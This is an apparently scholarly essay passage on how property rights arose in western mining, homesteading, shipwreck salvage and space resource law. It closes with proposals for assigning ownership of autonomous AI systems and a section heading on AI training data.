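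The hardest problem was underground, where each person could claim 300 feet along the vein and follow it down wherever it went, even beneath someone else's land. This rule made sense because nobody could tell from the surface where the ore would lead, but it also gave people a reason to keep their boundaries vague so they could later stretch them over a neighbor's discovery. When the Union and Princess company struck ore, the neighboring Yellow Jacket company widened its claim and argued that the strike was inside it.

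Nevada's legislature responded with a series of laws. It required written contracts for sales, told judges how to handle suits between neighboring mines, and gave companies a right to cross other people's land to reach their ore. It also set a time limit on old claims, which people had been reviving next to rich mines to extort money from the owners.

By August 1864, the courts had fallen behind, with more than 300 cases waiting for three judges. A local newspaper had accused one mining company of paying an earlier judge $25,000 to resign. The three judges then in office resigned too, after 3,500 people signed a petition against them. Libecap estimates that the leading mines spent at least $4.5 million on litigation, or 11% of their production costs. The figure is rough because it assumes that these mines paid half of the litigation costs an official estimated for the whole area.

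Teitelman (2020), in *The Properties of Capitalism*, concludes that the costs of lawsuits and production forced most small operators on the Comstock to give up their claims. They then went to work for the corporations or left the district.

Libecap's figures suggest that a small claim could survive on very rich ground, although its owner still had to pay to get the ore out. Eight mines in Gold Hill had claims only 10 to 55 feet long, yet they produced an average of about $1.5 million each between 1859 and 1865, with no recorded lawsuits. Short claims had less boundary to defend. Mines that went to court had claims averaging 1,265 feet, compared with 277 feet for the others.

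On the Comstock, most of the money came before the law had made claims secure. Investors had formed 86 corporations by the end of 1861, almost five years before Congress offered anyone full title. An index of four Comstock share prices jumped from about $600 to $974 in early 1866 after an ore strike. It showed no clear reaction to the federal mining law that July, although further discoveries make the law's effect hard to isolate. Few owners applied for title once they could. Owners seem to have wanted the law mainly to protect what they already held.

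### How distant investors got past the local rules

Local mining codes favored people on site. Miners wrote the codes at meetings that sometimes needed only six male claim holders, as Teitelman notes, and anyone nearby could take over an idle claim. An investor in New York could not easily attend the meetings or watch over a claim. Rossiter Raymond, an engineer who reported on western mines for the federal government, complained that "capital has been wronged by the regulations established by labor". The financier Jay Cooke and the New York firm Phelps, Dodge & Co. were among those who asked Congress to take more control.

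Teitelman may overstate how much of an obstacle the codes were. The Comstock had an early boom, and Libecap cites a government geologist's report that Colorado mines easily raised money in New York, Boston and Philadelphia as early as 1863. The codes probably made investment riskier and more expensive without preventing it. Investors could buy out the original claimants, form a corporation and hire lawyers.

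Some Nevadans tried to stop control of the mines from moving away. In 1862 the territorial legislature passed a bill requiring mining corporations from elsewhere to move their offices to Nevada or lose their corporate status. The owners objected, and Congress disallowed the bill in February 1863.

During the Civil War, Congress considered taking a share of what the mines produced, or selling mineral land for at least $50 an acre, with a limit of 40 acres per purchase. Mine owners fought these plans. Their main ally, Senator William Stewart of Nevada, had been a lawyer for several of the leading Comstock companies, and his bill passed in 1866.

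### The federal mining laws of 1866 to 1872

Stewart's 1866 law opened public mineral land to miners under their own local rules, protected the claims of those who got there first, and charged nothing for the ore. It also let the owner of a hard-rock mine buy full title, called a patent, for $5 an acre plus costs, but only if the owner had already invested at least $1,000 in the mine. That was 250 days' pay for a Comstock miner.

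Further laws in 1870 and 1872 kept the right to stake claims freely on public land. The 1872 law, which is still in force, overrode local limits on how many claims one party could make. The holder of an unpatented claim had to do $100 worth of labor or improvements on it each year, which equaled about 25 days' work at Comstock wages. Someone who bought a patent could leave the mine idle without losing it.

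Under the miners' codes, a man got a claim by reaching the ground first and kept it by working it. Congress preserved the first-come rule but let owners pay to be exempt from the work requirement.

The 1872 law also favored owners who could afford lawyers and geologists. Whoever held the apex of a vein, its point nearest the surface, could follow it underground even if someone else had claimed the same vein at another point. Finding the apex was difficult, and opposing sides often hired their own scientists to argue about where it was. James Douglas, a director of Phelps, Dodge, sued smaller competitors. In 1884 he realized that a neighboring company held the apex of a vein running through both firms' land, and bought the company.

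A patent could be very cheap. In 1994, according to Phenomenal World, the Interior Department sold 1,949 acres in Nevada to the mining corporation Barrick for just under $10,000. The land contained 30 million ounces of gold, worth about $11.4 billion at the time, before extraction costs. The government still collects no royalty from hard-rock mines on public land and does not know how much they produce. *Natural Resource Property Customs* (Ehrman, 2023) traces this to the gold rush, when miners refused to accept that the government owned the minerals, and nobody made them pay.

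Since 1993, most holders of unpatented claims have paid a yearly fee instead of doing the work. The fee began at $100 per claim and had risen to $140 by 2009, according to the Federal Register. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), the federal agency that administers the claims, now charges $200 for each hard-rock claim and, for surface deposits, $200 for every 20 acres or part of 20 acres, according to a BLM (2026) notice from February. A company can therefore hold 1,000 hard-rock claims for $200,000 a year without sending anyone to visit them.

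BLM's *Annual Maintenance and Assessment* explains that people with no more than ten claims nationwide can still work their claims instead of paying the maintenance fee. They must do $100 worth of labor or improvements on each claim, the same sum as in 1872, although it would now pay for hours of work rather than weeks. Drilling, sampling, building a road and surveying the rock all count. Early miners used the work requirement to stop anyone from holding ground without working it, but it has survived as a concession to small claimants.

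### Where the bargaining power went

The corporations that took over the small miners' claims still needed men to dig. In 1866 the mines of Virginia City and Gold Hill employed 1,386 laborers, who brought out 1,435 tons of ore a day, about a ton each. The Gould and Curry company's $1.5 million mill could not have run without the ore they dug. Nevada's miners had already gone on strike in 1864 after a wage cut. As Phenomenal World points out, they could stop production by refusing to work, and mining unions later used this power to win a share of the companies' wealth.

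The earlier wage formula helps explain this. Machinery greatly increased *Y*, what owners and miners could produce together, but did little to increase *b*, what an owner could produce without miners. An owner could usually replace one miner with another, so a miner bargaining alone might gain little from the larger *Y*. Replacing more than a thousand men at once would have been much harder, which is why miners needed unions.

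Some workers with rare skills could bargain on their own. Mine owners valued Cornishmen highly because they knew how to sink shafts and support them with timber. The geologist Clarence King reportedly never charged less than $5,000 to look at a mine, according to Clay and Wright in Cole and Ostrom's book. But as companies turned to mass production and poorer ores, college-trained engineers replaced many of the men who had learned mining underground.

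The miners could also vote, but this did not necessarily help them against their employers. Nevada's 1864 constitution replaced judges appointed by the president with elected ones. Libecap suggests that this suited the mining companies, because their many workers could help elect judges who favored the companies. The county containing the Comstock approved the constitution by 5,448 votes to 142.

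Unions mostly bargained over pay and conditions, not ownership of the mines. In October 2019, about 2,000 workers went on strike against Asarco, an Arizona copper company, after ten years without a raise, but they did not ask for a share of the ore. The company tried to keep its plants running with replacement workers, and a union local reported it to federal authorities for endangering health and the environment.

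Mining machinery made it much harder for a man without money to own a good mine, but unlike full automation, it did not eliminate the need for miners, who could still strike. Asarco had to look for replacements when its workers walked out. In a fully automated mine, the owner would have no workers to replace, and *b* would be as large as *Y*.

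## Preemption and homesteading: land for those who lived on it

Congress let mine owners pay to avoid the work requirement, but it still required people who claimed farmland to live on it. Settlers got more in return, gaining title to more than a million homesteads in the 16 westernmost states alone, while mining claims rarely led to full title.

The policy began as a concession to people who had settled on public land illegally. In the early decades of the United States, settlers had to buy public land before moving onto it, and the president could send soldiers to evict those who didn't.

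### Squatters and claim clubs

The government meant to raise money by selling its land. Surveyors marked out square-mile sections, officials auctioned them, and anyone could then buy what was left at the minimum price, usually $1.25 an acre. Many settlers, known as squatters, built cabins and ploughed fields years before the auction. This work made the land more valuable and gave them reason to fear that a richer bidder would take it.

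According to *Squatter Constitutions*, Iowa had more than 10,000 squatters by 1836, two years before the first public land sales there. Like squatters in most places, they formed claim clubs to protect themselves. *Claim Associations* describes a typical club as promising to defend each member's claim to 160 or 320 acres if he made some simple improvements. Near what became Burlington, settlers agreed in October 1833 that a cabin or five acres of ploughed land would be enough. The club's register recorded claims and transfers, so members could buy and sell land that none of them legally owned. At the auction, one bidder acted for the whole club, and the members tried to stop speculators from bidding against him. Gates (1968), in *History of Public Land Law Development*, doubts that any important sale between 1835 and 1860 took place without such a combination.

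The clubs treated claim jumpers as enemies, while many miners' codes gave them rights. This is probably because a farmer, unlike most miners, needed the same ground for years before his work brought a return.

A club could hold the price down to $1.25 an acre, but it could not give its members legal title or lend them the money to buy the land. Many squatters at the Burlington sale could not afford their own claims. They mixed there with speculators, whom a youth quoted by Gates recognized by their "smooth manner and a ruffled shirt". The low price also cost the public money, since a fair auction would have brought in more. *Change in Private Property Institutions* argues that scholars have studied how frontier property arose but neglected the century of conflict over what settlers should pay for it.

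### The right to buy first

Congress repeatedly forgave squatters, and more kept arriving. In 1830 it let settlers who had cultivated public land the year before buy up to 160 acres of it at the minimum price. This right of occupants to buy their land before anyone else can is called preemption. An 1838 act renewed the right for two years. In the first 19 months, settlers used it to claim 752,972 acres, less than half of what the government sold at auction in the same period. The act required claimants to live on the land themselves, because people had been hiring others to establish claims for them.

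Gates describes the bargain that made preemption permanent in 1841. Senator Henry Clay wanted to share the revenue from land sales among the states. To win western votes, he offered preemption, land for roads and canals, and a tenth of the proceeds from sales within each western state. The bill passed the House by 116 votes to 108 and the Senate by 28 to 23. Most Democrats opposed it, although they had long wanted preemption. The revenue sharing stopped in 1842, but preemption lasted until 1891.

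The *Act to appropriate the proceeds of the sales of the public lands* (1841), usually called the Preemption Act, applied to heads of families, widows, and single men over 21 who were citizens or had declared that they meant to become citizens. A settler had to go to the land "in person", live on it, improve it and build a house. If two people settled on the same quarter section (160 acres), the first to arrive had the right to buy. Claimants had to swear that they owned less than 320 acres elsewhere, were not settling in order to resell, and had no agreement to pass the title to somebody else. Anyone who lied could lose the land and the money paid for it.

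These rules were hard to enforce. By 1842 the head of the Land Office was reporting that people filed claims, stripped the timber and moved on.

The Homestead Act of 1862 did away with the price for people willing to stay longer.

| | Preemption (1841) | Homesteading (1862) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum area | 160 acres | 160 acres |
| Price | $1.25 an acre | A $10 fee and small charges |
| Residence | Until payment, due within a year on land already offered for sale | Five years |
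| Improvements | A house and some improvement | A house and cultivation |

The Homestead Act excluded people who had fought against the Union. Homesteaders could "commute" their claims by paying the minimum price after six months instead of waiting five years. Congress raised the six months to 14 in 1891. Homesteaders who left their land for more than six months could lose it, but this was a longer absence than the miners' codes typically allowed.

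### Why the government gave land away

Economists have long thought free land wasteful because it makes people settle too early. Suppose a railroad will reach a plot in ten years and make it worth $200, and anyone who farms it before then loses $40 a year. If the government sells the plot, a buyer can wait ten years and pay up to $200. If the government gives it to the first person who lives there, somebody will move in about five years before the railroad arrives to claim it before others do, and will lose about $200, the land's full value.

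*Homesteading and Property Rights* (Allen 1991) argues that homesteading was meant to bring settlers early. Other countries and Native nations also claimed much of the West, and the government could hold it more cheaply by attracting settlers than by stationing troops there. In the example, the government gives up $200 and gets five years of occupation. At the 1848 wage of $7 a month, $200 would have paid one soldier for less than two and a half years, not counting his food or transport. *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (Allen 2019) extends the argument to railroads, which received their first grant for a transcontinental line in the same year as the Homestead Act. Quick occupation secured federal ownership in practice, and the government could then sell other land.

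There is good evidence that officials thought this way. Frymer (2014), in *A Rush and a Push and the Land Is Ours*, notes that the army had only about 10,000 men for most of the first half of the nineteenth century. Jefferson proposed giving 160 acres each to young white men who would live in the Louisiana Territory, and thought New Orleans could be secured only by "planting on the spot the force which is to defend it". In 1842, during an expensive war with the Seminoles in Florida, Congress offered 160 acres to armed settlers who would build houses away from the forts. By 1844 these settlers had received more than 200,000 acres. Senator James Jones of Tennessee later called the frontier settler "as much a soldier as he who bears the musket".

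These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because a politician who wanted free land for his voters had an incentive to call them soldiers. The government's actions before 1800 are stronger evidence. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, feared that scattered settlers would start wars with Native nations, which the country could not afford. Congress therefore drew a boundary line and ordered troops to evict squatters beyond it. Those squatters cleared and ploughed land just as homesteaders did later, and the main difference was that the government found their presence dangerous and later settlers' presence useful.

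Mexico had the same idea but carried it out badly. It wanted loyal settlers in Texas to keep the United States out, which could work only if they were willing to accept Mexican rule. Yet it let local leaders hand out land to American businessmen, and in 1832 it abandoned its northern garrisons. Texas's population grew from 2,500 in 1821 to over 40,000 in 1836, the year it declared independence. Only about 3,500 of those residents were Mexican citizens.

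Secession explains the timing of the Homestead Act better than military need does. Southern members of Congress had blocked free land for years because they expected it to produce more states without slavery, and the act passed easily once they had left. By then the Union had an enormous army, though it was busy fighting the Confederacy.

### Settlers as voters

Libecap (2018), in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, offers a more political explanation. Small farmers, people who hoped to become small farmers and often to speculate in land, and territorial politicians who needed enough residents for statehood formed a powerful coalition in Congress. Until the conservation movement, hardly anyone lobbied for the government to keep its land.

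This explanation is compatible with Allen's theory, but it fits the 1841 bargain better. Clay gave the West preemption because he needed its votes, not because he needed settlers to guard a border. Squatters had bargaining power that few gold miners had in 1848, because western states already had seats in Congress and each new state would add more. A western senator could also support something the East wanted in exchange for free land.

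But living in a territory did not by itself bring representation. California became a state in 1850, two years after the gold discovery. New Mexico had around 50,000 formerly Mexican citizens when the United States took it over, but did not become a state until 1912. Frymer quotes a series of congressional reports that objected to the residents' race or language. Congress wanted a white, English-speaking majority before it granted statehood, and it used land policy to try to create one.

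### Who got the land

According to the National Archives, homesteaders had received about 270 million acres by 1986, when the last claim ended in Alaska. That is more than one and a half times the area of Texas. Libecap cites an estimate that settlers had secured another 175 million acres under the preemption acts. Congress also granted railroads roughly 130 million acres, and the government gave veterans more than 61 million. Veterans could sell the warrants that entitled them to this land, so much of it went to other people.

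Many settlers who filed homestead claims never got a homestead. Between 1863 and 1920, settlers filed 2.76 million claims covering 438 million acres. Homesteads made up 270 million acres in total, so even if all of them came from those claims, claims to at least 168 million acres ended some other way. Some settlers failed or gave up, and others may have bought their land early. A plot could also be counted more than once if a second settler claimed it after the first left.

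It is much harder to tell how much land went to people who never meant to farm it, because false claimants swore the same oath as honest ones. Commutation gave them an obvious opportunity, since someone could live on good timberland for six months, pay $200, and then sell the land to a lumber company. Later laws closed some of these loopholes by lengthening the wait and reserving timber and minerals for the government.

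### The people who already lived there

The United States took this land from Native Americans, who already lived on and used it. Congress gave their occupation some legal weight, since the Preemption Act covered only land on which the government had extinguished "Indian title", usually by treaty. But American law regarded that title as a right to occupy land that the federal government ultimately owned. Tribes could not sell their land as they chose, so a tribe that had lived on land for generations had a weaker right to it than a homesteader gained in five years.

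Even that weaker right lasted only while tribes were strong enough to make the government bargain. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard 2024) describes how treaties before about 1870 left large areas to the Plains tribes, and how the government took much of that land once its army was stronger. In 1877 it reduced Sioux land from 134 million acres to 15 million. In the early 1890s, federal commissioners failed to get the Kiowa to agree to a deal and then took an altered version with forged signatures to Washington. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, challenged it, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903.

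Starting in 1887, Congress broke up reservations by giving each tribal member a parcel, often 160 acres, and opening the "surplus" land to outsiders. By 1934 this policy had removed 90 to 100 million acres from reservations, about two-thirds of all tribal land.

The Oklahoma land run of 1889 shows that being on the land first could count for little. The government had acquired the land from the Creeks in 1866. At noon on April 22, an official fired a gun and settlers raced in to claim nearly 2 million acres that day. Anyone who had entered earlier, a "sooner", lost the right to claim land. In 1905 the Cherokees and four other tribes in neighboring Indian Territory proposed a state of their own, Sequoyah, but Congress never voted on it.

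Most homesteading came after the West was militarily secure. Of about 1.27 million homesteads in the 16 western states, 63% date from after 1895. Allen and Leonard think the government still wanted settlers because it feared losing in court. If judges found that the government had taken land illegally, they would be reluctant to evict thousands of farmers, so a tribe could at best hope for compensation.

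To test this, Allen and Leonard matched each land title to how the government had acquired the area. They classed an area as "taken" if, for example, the government had acted unilaterally or had never ratified the treaty. After 1895, settlers in taken areas were 8.4 percentage points more likely to homestead their land than to buy it, compared with an average of 77.9%. The difference remained when they accounted for soil, railroads and distance to reservations. Immigration and federal irrigation projects did not explain it either.

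The result shows more clearly where people homesteaded than why Congress let them. According to Allen and Leonard, doubtful title lowered the price of taken land, and buyers would not pay $1.25 an acre for land worth less. Homesteaders would then have ended up on taken land even if nobody in Washington had planned it. The government also required many buyers of surplus reservation land to live on it, even though they were already paying. This is better evidence of a plan, because the rule would make little sense if the government had wanted only the money.

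Whether or not Congress planned it, occupation strengthened the settlers' position in court. In 1984 the Supreme Court acknowledged that a reservation might shrink in practice where many settlers had moved in, even if no law had clearly reduced it. In 2005 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a tribe in New York could not rekindle "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold".

This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that occupying and working land creates a right to it. If it did, the people whom homesteaders replaced would have had the strongest claims. Locke's followers could answer that hunting and herding do not count as labor on the soil, but many Native Americans farmed. Occupation did reliably make people harder to remove, and courts and legislatures then decided whose removal was worth the effort.

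### How the first owners shaped what came later

Land was distributed unusually equally among the settlers themselves. Libecap contrasts this with Latin America, where the Spanish and Portuguese crowns kept ownership and granted elites the use of huge tracts. Native people and immigrants worked these estates as tenants or bound laborers. The landowning families also dominated politics and sometimes resisted development that might have weakened them.

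North America's cheap land attracted far more migrants than Latin America did. About 34 million people moved to the United States between 1820 and 1920, compared with perhaps 7 million to Latin America. Poorer migrants often gained the most from arriving early on the frontier. Small farmers also paid for schools, and by 1850 the rural North had higher enrollment than most of Europe. Farmers who owned their land could also borrow against it, which tenants could not do.

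Libecap does not test whether land distribution caused these differences, and other economists emphasize climate, disease, and the size of the native population that colonizers could put to work. Libecap replies that Argentina, Uruguay and Chile had temperate land suitable for family farms, yet large owners got the best of it. This reasonably answers the argument from climate, but it leaves open whether small farms made politics more equal or whether ordinary men who could already vote demanded small farms. The history of preemption suggests that voters had at least some influence on how land was distributed.

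### Wages for being there

Settlers worked for their farms, and many Americans thought the work entitled them to the land. In 1880 a federal commission endorsed the maxim that "He who tills the soil should own the soil". But the government evicted people who did the same work in places where it did not want them, and it disregarded the work of Native farmers. Labor seems to have decided which of the approved settlers got a particular plot. The decision to give settlers land at all seems to have depended on their votes and on the government's need for people on the ground, so homesteaders received land partly for living there.

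None of these scholars considers machines, so what follows is inference. Settlers got good terms partly because the government had a small army and a continent to hold, and could achieve little without them (a low *b* in the earlier wage formula). A government whose machines could patrol a remote territory, build roads and farm the land would have a much higher *b*, and could keep the land or sell it to the highest bidder. If the machines obeyed their commander, the government would also avoid Mexico's problem in Texas, where the settlers turned against the government that had let them in.

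Even with production fully automated, a government that expected to lose a land dispute in court might still give the land to human settlers, as long as it cared what the court decided. Homesteaders protected doubtful federal claims because judges and politicians did not want to turn families out of their homes. A court could order a fleet of tractors off disputed land with far less hesitation.

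## Whether machines can take possession of new ground

The Preemption Act of 1841 required settlers to go to the land in person. Gold miners were less strict and let a man keep his hole while he was away if he left his tools in it. If a robot could take possession of unowned ground, its owner could claim that ground without sending anyone. Governments have already claimed nearly all the land on Earth, so the most useful court cases are about shipwrecks, and the largest unclaimed territory is in space.

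### What counts as possession

Open Casebook's *Allocation* points out that reasonable people disagree about what it takes to possess an unowned thing. *Sunken Treasures*, a 1993 law review comment, lists two elements: a clear act that makes the claim public, and useful labor that the law is meant to reward. In one California case, two parties claimed San Francisco's Potrero district through different earlier possessors. The outcome depended on whether the first of those possessors had done anything clear enough to count as possession.

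Courts also look for control and intent. In a case about the *Andrea Doria*, a liner that sank in 1956, a judge held that a finder gets title by "taking possession of the property and exercising dominion or control over it", according to i-law's *Preliminary injunction granted to salvor of wreck of "Andrea Doria"*. The finder must also intend to possess the property, according to Liskow's *Treasure Salvage and the Law of Finds*.

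Taking possession does not obviously require the possessor to be there. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805 about a fox, the judges held that chasing an animal was not enough to own it. But they accepted that a hunter could possess one by securing it in a net, and a net can catch an animal while the hunter is away.

### The robot at the SS Central America

In 1989 a federal court in Virginia accepted that a company could take possession of a shipwreck using a robot. Until then, salvors had normally sent divers. The wreck was the SS Central America, which sank in a hurricane in 1857 with a cargo of gold from the California gold rush. The Columbus-America Discovery Group found it a mile and a half down in the late 1980s, using a robotic submersible, and asked the court to keep away other teams that were searching for it. Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016) describes the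 decision as the start of "telepossession".

Under the court's test, the salvor had to locate the wreck, have live images of it, have robotic arms on or near it that people at the surface could direct, and intend to control the site. Deliberately leaving objects in place could count as control.

Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* calls the submersible autonomous, but Nextgov describes people controlling it. Nextgov is probably right, given the third part of the test. *Broadcasting Video Online from 5000 Feet Underwater* (Spencer, 2012) reports that underwater robots of this kind usually have a cable to the surface and cannot act alone.

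A mining robot could meet most of the requirements for possession with nobody near it. It could find ore, send back live video and start drilling, and its owner could announce an intention to keep the site. The requirement that people direct the machine is harder to meet. An owner who could watch and take over at any moment might well satisfy a court. The case would be weaker if the robot chose its own sites and reported once a month, because for weeks nobody would know which ground they were supposed to be controlling.

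The hunter's net suggests a way around this problem, since a hunter intends to own whatever the net catches without knowing what it will be. A court would need an argument like this for Mars, where nobody on Earth could direct a machine in real time because radio signals take between about three and 22 minutes to get there.

### Keeping others out without owning anything

The 1989 order gave Columbus-America the right to salvage the wreck without interference, but not ownership of the gold. The same court declared Columbus-America the owner in 1990. An appeals court reversed that in 1992 because the insurers who had paid claims on the gold in the 1850s had not abandoned it. Columbus-America eventually received 90% of the recovered gold as a salvage award.

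In *Recovery Limited Partnership v. The Wrecked and Abandoned Vessel, S.S. Central America*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described the choice between claiming a wreck as a salvor and claiming it as a finder. A salvor can exclude everyone else from the site but gets only a lien, a claim to be paid out of the property's value. A finder gets title to whatever he brings up but cannot stop others from looking. When Columbus-America's backers later asked for title to thousands of artifacts, the court refused because they had already enjoyed years of exclusive access.

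A salvor does not have to stay at the wreck to keep exclusive access to it. According to MarineLink, the court will order others to keep away "whether or not he is present". The salvor starts the process by bringing the court a piece of the ship, and a lump of coal was enough in the case of the Central America.

The salvor does have to keep working to keep its exclusive rights. In 1996 the Virginia court let the company salvaging the Titanic keep its rights because it had been diligent, kept its operations going and had a real prospect of success. This is fairly close to the requirement that miners work their claims, except that a judge applies it. The salvor can use robots to do the work.

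### Why a space miner can own the ore but not the ground

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents countries from acquiring the Moon and other celestial bodies the way they once acquired the American West. Article II rules out "national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Settlers or robots could stay for a century without giving their government title to the land.

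The treaty's meaning for companies is less clear. Zitelmann, in *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, calls the matter unresolved because the treaty does not explicitly mention private ownership. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* argues that this omission is not a loophole. Article VI requires governments to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space, and treats those activities as national ones. A company's claim to land would therefore count as its country's claim. This seems the better reading, since otherwise a government could get around Article II by setting up a company.

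A 2015 US law allows Americans and American companies that extract resources from an asteroid or the Moon to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" them, but gives them no right to the ground the resources came from. Under Luxembourg's 2017 law, people can also own space resources, and companies based there can apply for permission to collect them. Japan and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws on space resources, and Japan was the first country to authorize a mission.

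Supporters compare this to fishing. Nobody owns the high seas, but a fisherman owns the fish he catches there because, in Locke's theory, he has mixed his labor with them. But minerals, unlike fish, don't reproduce, so each ton that one miner removes is gone for everyone else, as The Space Review points out. Some lawyers also think minerals still in the ground are part of the celestial body, in which case Article II would cover them too. According to The Space Review, the American interpretation probably won't become settled law until a company has extracted something and sold it.

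The 2015 law can be compared to the treatment of the miners of 1848, who kept the gold they dug from federal land that none of them could legally acquire. Some space advocates have instead likened it to the Homestead Act, which is misleading because homesteaders got land.

A space miner is thus in roughly the same position as someone who finds treasure, owning what comes up but having little power to keep others away. According to another article in The Space Review, companies will be nervous about investing if miners from other countries can mine the same asteroid. A government that drove those miners away might be exercising the sovereignty that Article II forbids. On a small asteroid, a single mine might leave no room for anyone else, which would look very much like owning the asteroid.

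### Safety zones and wandering robots

The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, give miners a little more protection. A country can announce a safety zone around its operation, and the other signatories agree to coordinate with it before doing anything there that might cause harmful interference. The zone should be no bigger than the operation needs and should end when the operation does. Signatories also promise to respect free access, so a miner cannot use the zone to refuse entry.

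If a rival's robot entered a mining site on land the miner did not own, the miner could hardly sue for trespass. In *When robots trespass*, Simmons suggests a claim for interference with business, based on *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, an old English case about a pond where Keeble trapped wild ducks. Keeble did not own ducks he had yet to catch, but the court let him recover damages because his neighbor had maliciously disturbed his trade. It added that the neighbor would have been free to set up a competing pond. By the same reasoning, a company could presumably land next to a mine and start digging.

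The treaty protects machines better than it protects claims. Under Article VIII, landing an object on a celestial body does not change who owns the object, and according to The Space Review this prevents anyone else from salvaging it. A miner in the California gold rush who left his tools in a hole for a week could lose his claim to it. But a company whose robot broke down on a good deposit would still own the robot, and a newcomer might have no right to move it.

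### Whether whoever arrives first should own the ground

Zitelmann wants to change the law so that people can own land in space if they reach it, develop it and put it to productive use, whether they do the work with robots or settlers. If SpaceX built permanent settlements on Mars, it would get an area about the size of Singapore, or 0.0005% of the planet. The company could put the land into an investment trust and sell shares to pay for the project. Someone who met the same conditions on a small asteroid would own all of it.

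The main argument for property rights in space is that nobody will pay for a settlement without the prospect of owning it. Zitelmann thinks the lack of these rights is one reason why people have done so little in space since the Moon landings.

But strong property rights can also cause waste. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) links the form of waste to whether the first possessor gets the whole stock of a resource or only a one-time flow from it. The 2015 law covers only the flow, so each miner has a reason to dig before the others do. If the law gave away whole asteroids, companies would race to arrive. Suppose two firms had an equal chance of being first to an asteroid worth $10 billion. Each might spend almost $5 billion on the race, and together they would spend nearly the asteroid's full value.

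A bigger worry is that one company or country might take most of the available resources. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the major challenges from advanced AI. They expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years, and want work on property law for space to start now. Congress took 18 years after the discovery of gold in California to pass a mining law. If events moved ten times as fast, lawmakers would have less than two years to do the equivalent.

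A head start could be decisive even if the leader attacks no one and breaks no rules. Suppose robots on the Moon build more robots, and the fleet doubles every year. A rival that lands an identical first robot three years later will have one-eighth as many robots for as long as both fleets keep doubling. If each robot takes the same amount of material, the leader ends up with 89% of everything the two collect.

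One Singapore-sized plot would leave plenty of room for competitors, as Zitelmann says, but a company that earned a plot for each settlement and doubled its settlements every year would own all of Mars in about 18 years. The proposal therefore needs a limit on how many plots an owner can hold, like the one in most early mining codes.

Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a latecomer left with a small fraction of the rest would still have far more energy than humanity uses today. This is a good answer to worries about poverty but not about power, because the leader would have so much more.

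### The frontier that was not empty

Zitelmann takes the American squatter as his historical model. He quotes the economist Hernando de Soto, who describes pioneers insisting that their labor, not paper titles, made the land theirs. Governments later legalized what they had done.

This history leaves out the people who already lived there. *Original Assignment of Private Property* notes that colonists could treat American land as available under Locke's theory because they regarded Indians as still living in a state of nature. Arguments for space claims that cite the frontier rely on a precedent in which settlers called occupied land empty.

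The Moon and Mars have no known inhabitants to displace, so the criticism cannot apply in the same way. It still partly applies, because the argument for settlers also assumed that people who had not worked the land had no interest in it. The Outer Space Treaty rejects that assumption by calling the use of space "the province of all mankind". Countries without rockets would lose their share of that interest if robots could turn Mars into private land before anyone from those countries could get there.

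The squatters are also a poor guide to how secure such titles would be, because squatters could rely on their claim clubs and votes. A company whose robots were alone on Mars would have no neighbors to recognize its claim and would need governments on Earth to enforce it.

### Machines that build machines, and AI that nobody owns

Whoever owned the first robots would probably own the ones they built. Under the doctrine of accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, so a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. Accession would give the leader in the example above every later generation of the fleet, even with little or no human supervision.

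Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, asks what happens when nobody can tell who the first owner was. In one of Fagan's examples, software that writes, sends and charges for an email newsletter could go on collecting subscriptions and paying its bills even if the record of its owner disappeared. In a related case, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that when AI agents create other agents without instructions from anybody, nobody owns the new agents.

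Fagan's main concern is tax. An AI tax preparer with no known owner might pay no tax and undercut competitors that do. People might then hide their ownership, keep using the system, and let it drive the taxed businesses out of the market.

Fagan would assign owners by using existing property rules:

- If someone can trace the AI to its creator, it belongs to the creator by accession. This includes agents that the original AI created without instructions.
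- If nobody can trace it but it runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it belongs to them, also by accession.
- If nobody can trace it and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, it belongs to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it.

Where capturing an AI would cost more than it was worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

The rules for traceable systems and private servers seem sensible, because they put responsibility on someone who is easy to find. The cloud rule is riskier because it rewards breaking into software, and an intruder might not know, or might pretend not to know, that the software had an owner. Claim jumping caused similar trouble, but miners could inspect a site for signs that someone was already working it.

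First possession in the cloud would also probably favor large companies. A gold miner needed only a shovel, but the first party to decrypt a well-protected AI would likely have a lot of computing power, and might be the cloud provider itself.

### What the law offers small claimants

Existing law offers small claimants almost nothing like the old limits on claims. The 2015 law does not cap how much one company can extract or make anyone give up an idle site. Federal mining law on Earth has no overall cap either, and it lets most holders pay a fee instead of working their claims. Safety zones should end when the operation does, and salvors must be diligent, but a company can use robots to meet both conditions.

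This weakness would remain even if lawmakers copied the miners' work requirement. The requirement spread claims around because a man could dig in only one place at a time. A company with 1,000 robots could work 1,000 claims at once without breaking the rule. To prevent waste and purely paper claims on asteroids, Myers (2015) proposes the doctrine of appropriation, which western states use to give water to the first person who uses it. That might stop speculators from holding asteroids they never visit, but it would not limit a company that mined every asteroid it claimed.

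A limit on the number of claims per person would still be effective against robots, provided companies could not evade it by inventing members, as some did in California. Neither the US nor the Luxembourg law includes such a limit.

The treaty's ban on owning the ground is the best protection small claimants have. A newcomer may land near the largest mine on the Moon and dig, as long as there is room and minerals remain, but the newcomer has to get there. Spencer describes how scuba gear set off a "gold rush" among treasure hunters by making it cheap to work down to about 150 feet underwater. The law let anyone try to recover a deeper wreck, but only well-financed salvage companies could do it.

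## Who owns the data AI learns from and the work it produces

People wrote most of the text that AI models learn from, and developers copied much of it without asking or paying. If labor gives people a claim to what they make, these writers have a strong one, but American law has so far brought money to only a minority of them.

### Taking first and settling ownership later

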